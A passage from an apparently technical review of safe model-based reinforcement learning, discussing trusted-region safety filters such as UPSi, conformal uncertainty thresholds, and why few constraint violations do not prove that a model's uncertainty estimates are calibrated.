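Wendl and colleagues trained most of their cautious policies in simulators with randomly varied physical properties, such as the length of a pole or the strength of a motor. They penalised actions whose outcomes differed a lot between the variations, which makes the policy cautious about the properties they chose to vary. In one simulated test, they trained the policy on a car model without interaction between tyres and ground, then ran it on a model that included this interaction. SOOPER still met the constraint, so a good margin can cover some effects that the training simulator lacks, though it is hard to say in advance how many it can cover on another machine.

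A policy trained on recorded data has a similar weakness. The penalty for leaving the data relies on the ensemble's members disagreeing strongly there, and the engineer has to check this for the ensemble in use. Running the cautious policy gives more direct evidence, because the engineer can count its violations without using the model. But that evidence covers only the states the policy normally visits, and a fallback may have to start from other states.

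### UPSi: trusting the model only in one region

UPSi requires accurate predictions only inside a trusted region, rather than a valid error bound everywhere, and it rejects plans that leave the region. A state and action belong to the region if the ratio of noise variance to total variance, v / (v + σ²), averaged over the coordinates, is at least a threshold ξ. Frauenknecht and colleagues advise setting ξ close to 1. With ξ = 0.9, σ may be at most a third of the noise standard deviation.

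The filter takes the action that the learning agent proposes and changes it as little as possible, so that every predicted state stays within the safety limits and the region, and the plan ends in a set of states where the system can remain safe. The theorem says that the predicted regions contain every state the system can reach, provided that the noise is bounded and several other assumptions hold:

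- **The mean prediction has no bias.** Repeated pushes can test this at the inputs an engineer tries, but the assumption covers every input in the region.
- **The networks never underestimate the noise.** Squared prediction errors include both noise and bias, so if they average less than v, the noise estimate is high enough on average. A single state may still be an exception.
- **More training never makes things worse.** The noise estimates have to improve and the region has to grow with each episode. An engineer can recompute the ratio at stored states after each update to see whether any have dropped out. Retraining a network gives no guarantee that none will.
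- **The dynamics, the noise and the ratio change smoothly.** Physics may provide limits for some machines, but a foot striking the ground violates the assumption.

UPSi also needs an initial controller that keeps the system in a safe set, and enough data from that controller for the first trusted region to include the safe set.

The ratio doesn't test the first assumption. The straight-line networks in the earlier example all made the same wrong prediction, so their ratio is 1 and UPSi would treat that prediction as fully reliable. Overestimating the noise has the same effect because it raises the ratio. If the noise estimate collapses toward zero, as in the four-legged robot's model, the ratio falls and the filter treats almost no predictions as reliable, which is a safer failure.

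#### How UPSi performed

Of the four systems, UPSi had the most direct test of its predictions. Frauenknecht and colleagues trained an ensemble on 30,000 simulated runs of a cart with a pole and gave the method the true noise limit and smoothness constants. They then simulated 100,000 trajectories, all of which stayed inside the predicted regions. A simpler calculation that ignored the linearisation error produced regions that still contained the vast majority of the trajectories.

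All 100,000 trajectories started from the same state and followed the same plan, so they test the treatment of noise thoroughly but test the model's error along only one path. The researchers also used a very accurate model and assumed that the path lay in the trusted region, so the test can't show whether the ratio identifies the right region when data are scarce.

In the learning experiments, Frauenknecht and colleagues used the simpler calculation. They set the smoothness constants to zero, required only the centre of each predicted region to be in the trusted region, and allowed violations of the planning constraints at a high penalty. If the planner finds no solution, the system follows its last successful plan, and when that runs out, it applies the learning agent's action unfiltered. They acknowledge that these simplifications break the formal guarantees.

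In simulation, UPSi still had consistently fewer violations than an earlier ensemble-based filter without a trusted region, with similar reward. The reduction in violations was larger for the cart with a pole and for a drone with 12 state variables than for a pendulum. This supports the idea that avoiding uncertain regions helps, especially when the planner has more ways to exploit the model. The planner was too slow to run on a real robot.

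#### Setting the threshold from data

Seo and colleagues (2025) use conformal prediction, rather than a guess, to set the uncertainty threshold for their safety filter's trusted region. The filter works in a latent space, which is a network's compressed description of its observations.

A conformal threshold on disagreement controls how often the filter flags a familiar case, but not how often it accepts a bad prediction, because the calculation uses only disagreement and not the prediction errors. For example, Khan and Šiljak's alarm went off less often on the slippery floor than in ordinary runs, although the errors were larger. To support a safety claim, the engineer also has to measure the errors of predictions whose disagreement falls below the threshold.

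### Do few violations mean that the model is calibrated?

A low violation count is good evidence that a system worked on the tasks tested, but much weaker evidence that its σ is accurate. Suppose the model predicts σ = 0.03 m when the real standard deviation of its errors is 0.09 m, and the agent never plans to go beyond 0.60 m on a track with a wall at 1.00 m. From 0.60 m, the wall is 13 standard deviations away according to the model and 4.4 in reality. The cart would crash about once in 220,000 pushes, and the engineer would probably never discover that σ is three times too small. The error would start to matter once the agent learned that it could get more reward by driving closer to the wall.

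A σ that is far too large also prevents violations, as does a cautious policy that takes over often or a penalty weight that the researchers tuned until the violations stopped.

Averaging cost over episodes is the correct way to check a limit on expected cost, but it can hide the rare failures that a calibration test should find. In Safety Gym, As and colleagues averaged the cost over 50 episodes and compared the result with a budget of 25. If a robot spent all 1,000 steps of one episode in a hazard, at a cost of 1 per step, and had no cost in the other 49, the average would be 20 and the policy would pass.

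The real-world tests are also short. SBSRL's three runs on the race car total 225 learning episodes. Even if these episodes were independent and none exceeded the budget, the violation rate could be as high as 1.3% per episode. They are not independent, because the episodes in each run came from one learning process and all three runs used the same car.

Comparisons with agents that ignore uncertainty are more informative. On the pendulum, the cart and the race car, agents that planned with only the mean prediction did worse on safety than agents that also used the spread of the predictions, σ. This suggests that σ was larger in at least some of the places where the mean was dangerously wrong. These results are evidence that σ helps rank predictions by how wrong they are likely to be, but they don't show whether its size is accurate.

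An engineer can check whether σ is the right size using data these systems already collect. Each new episode consists of transitions the current model has not yet trained on. If the engineer saves the model before the episode, computing its standardised residuals afterwards adds almost no work and no risk to the robot. However, the residuals will come only from states the agent considered safe enough to visit.
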